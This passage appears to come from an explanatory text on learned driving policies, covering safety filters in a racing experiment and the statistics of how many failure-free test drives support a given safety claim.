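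Cao and Borrelli also prove that the policy's actions in the training states approach the safe ones if each safety step moves them mostly in the right direction. That condition didn't hold in the racing experiment. The policy's action failed the filter's check in only 6% to 7.5% of the states, but the same network chooses the actions in all states, so correcting some actions changes others. Between 88% and 95% of the change from each block of safety steps was in states that needed no correction.

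The theorem therefore doesn't explain the fall from 15% to 1%. Cao and Borrelli attribute it to the training data. The safety steps changed where the car drove during training, so the expert labelled more useful states. When they trained a new policy only to copy the expert, using data from a run with safety steps, it had violations in 13 of 360 episodes. A policy trained the same way on data from an ordinary run had violations in 110.

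The 1% is an average over six separately trained networks. Four had no violations in 120 episodes each, one had two, and one had five. Anyone who wants to use one of the four clean networks needs to know how strongly 120 episodes without a violation support its safety.

### How many clean test drives are enough?

If a policy fails on a share p of drives, independently each time, the chance of n drives without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the test has to be one that a policy with p = 0.001 would pass at most 5% of the time:

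0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p drives without a failure, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The 120 failure-free racing episodes support only a claim that the failure rate is below 2.5%. For the car in MetaDrive, a claim of below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 full-length drives, or 83 hours, and a claim of below 1 in 100,000 would take almost a year of continuous driving.

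The test can allow some failures, provided the tester decides beforehand how many. Allowing one failure requires about 4,740 drives, and allowing two requires about 6,290. Extending a test only after seeing a failure gives a bad policy extra chances to pass.

A policy is likely to pass only if it is much safer than the claim requires. One that fails once in 2,000 drives has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it can fail only about once in 28,000 drives.

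This calculation doesn't depend on how the policy learned, so it applies equally to policies trained from demonstrations, takeovers or preferences. It does require that the policy no longer changes and that the drives are independent. Li and colleagues tested HACO on 50 road scenes. If the scene alone determines whether the car fails, driving each scene 60 times would give 3,000 drives but only 50 independent results. If the car never failed, the test would then show only that it fails in fewer than 5.8% of scenes.

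### When the test differs from everyday use

A test result applies to the mix of situations in the test. If no kind of drive is more than k times as common in everyday use as in the test, the failure rate is at most k times as high, by the same addition as for the quantilizer. This bound doesn't cover situations that never came up in the test.

Rare situations are nearly as bad. If one test drive in 1,000 involves a cyclist, 3,000 drives include about three. Even if the car succeeds on all three, it could still, at 95% confidence, fail on as many as 63% of drives with cyclists. In a city where cyclists appear on a tenth of drives, those failures alone would give an overall failure rate of 6.3%. A tester can do better by choosing 3,000 drives with cyclists, but must already know that cyclists matter.

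Testing the car with its filter switched on can reveal errors in the filter's model, such as weaker brakes on wet roads, if enough drives take place in the rain. It can also reveal hazards that the filter's designer never considered, if somebody recognises them as failures. A sensor can count collisions, but a person has to judge whether the car pushed in at a junction. If reviewers miss 20% of failures at random, the test needs 3,750 clean drives instead of 3,000, but extra drives can't compensate for a type of failure that every reviewer misses.
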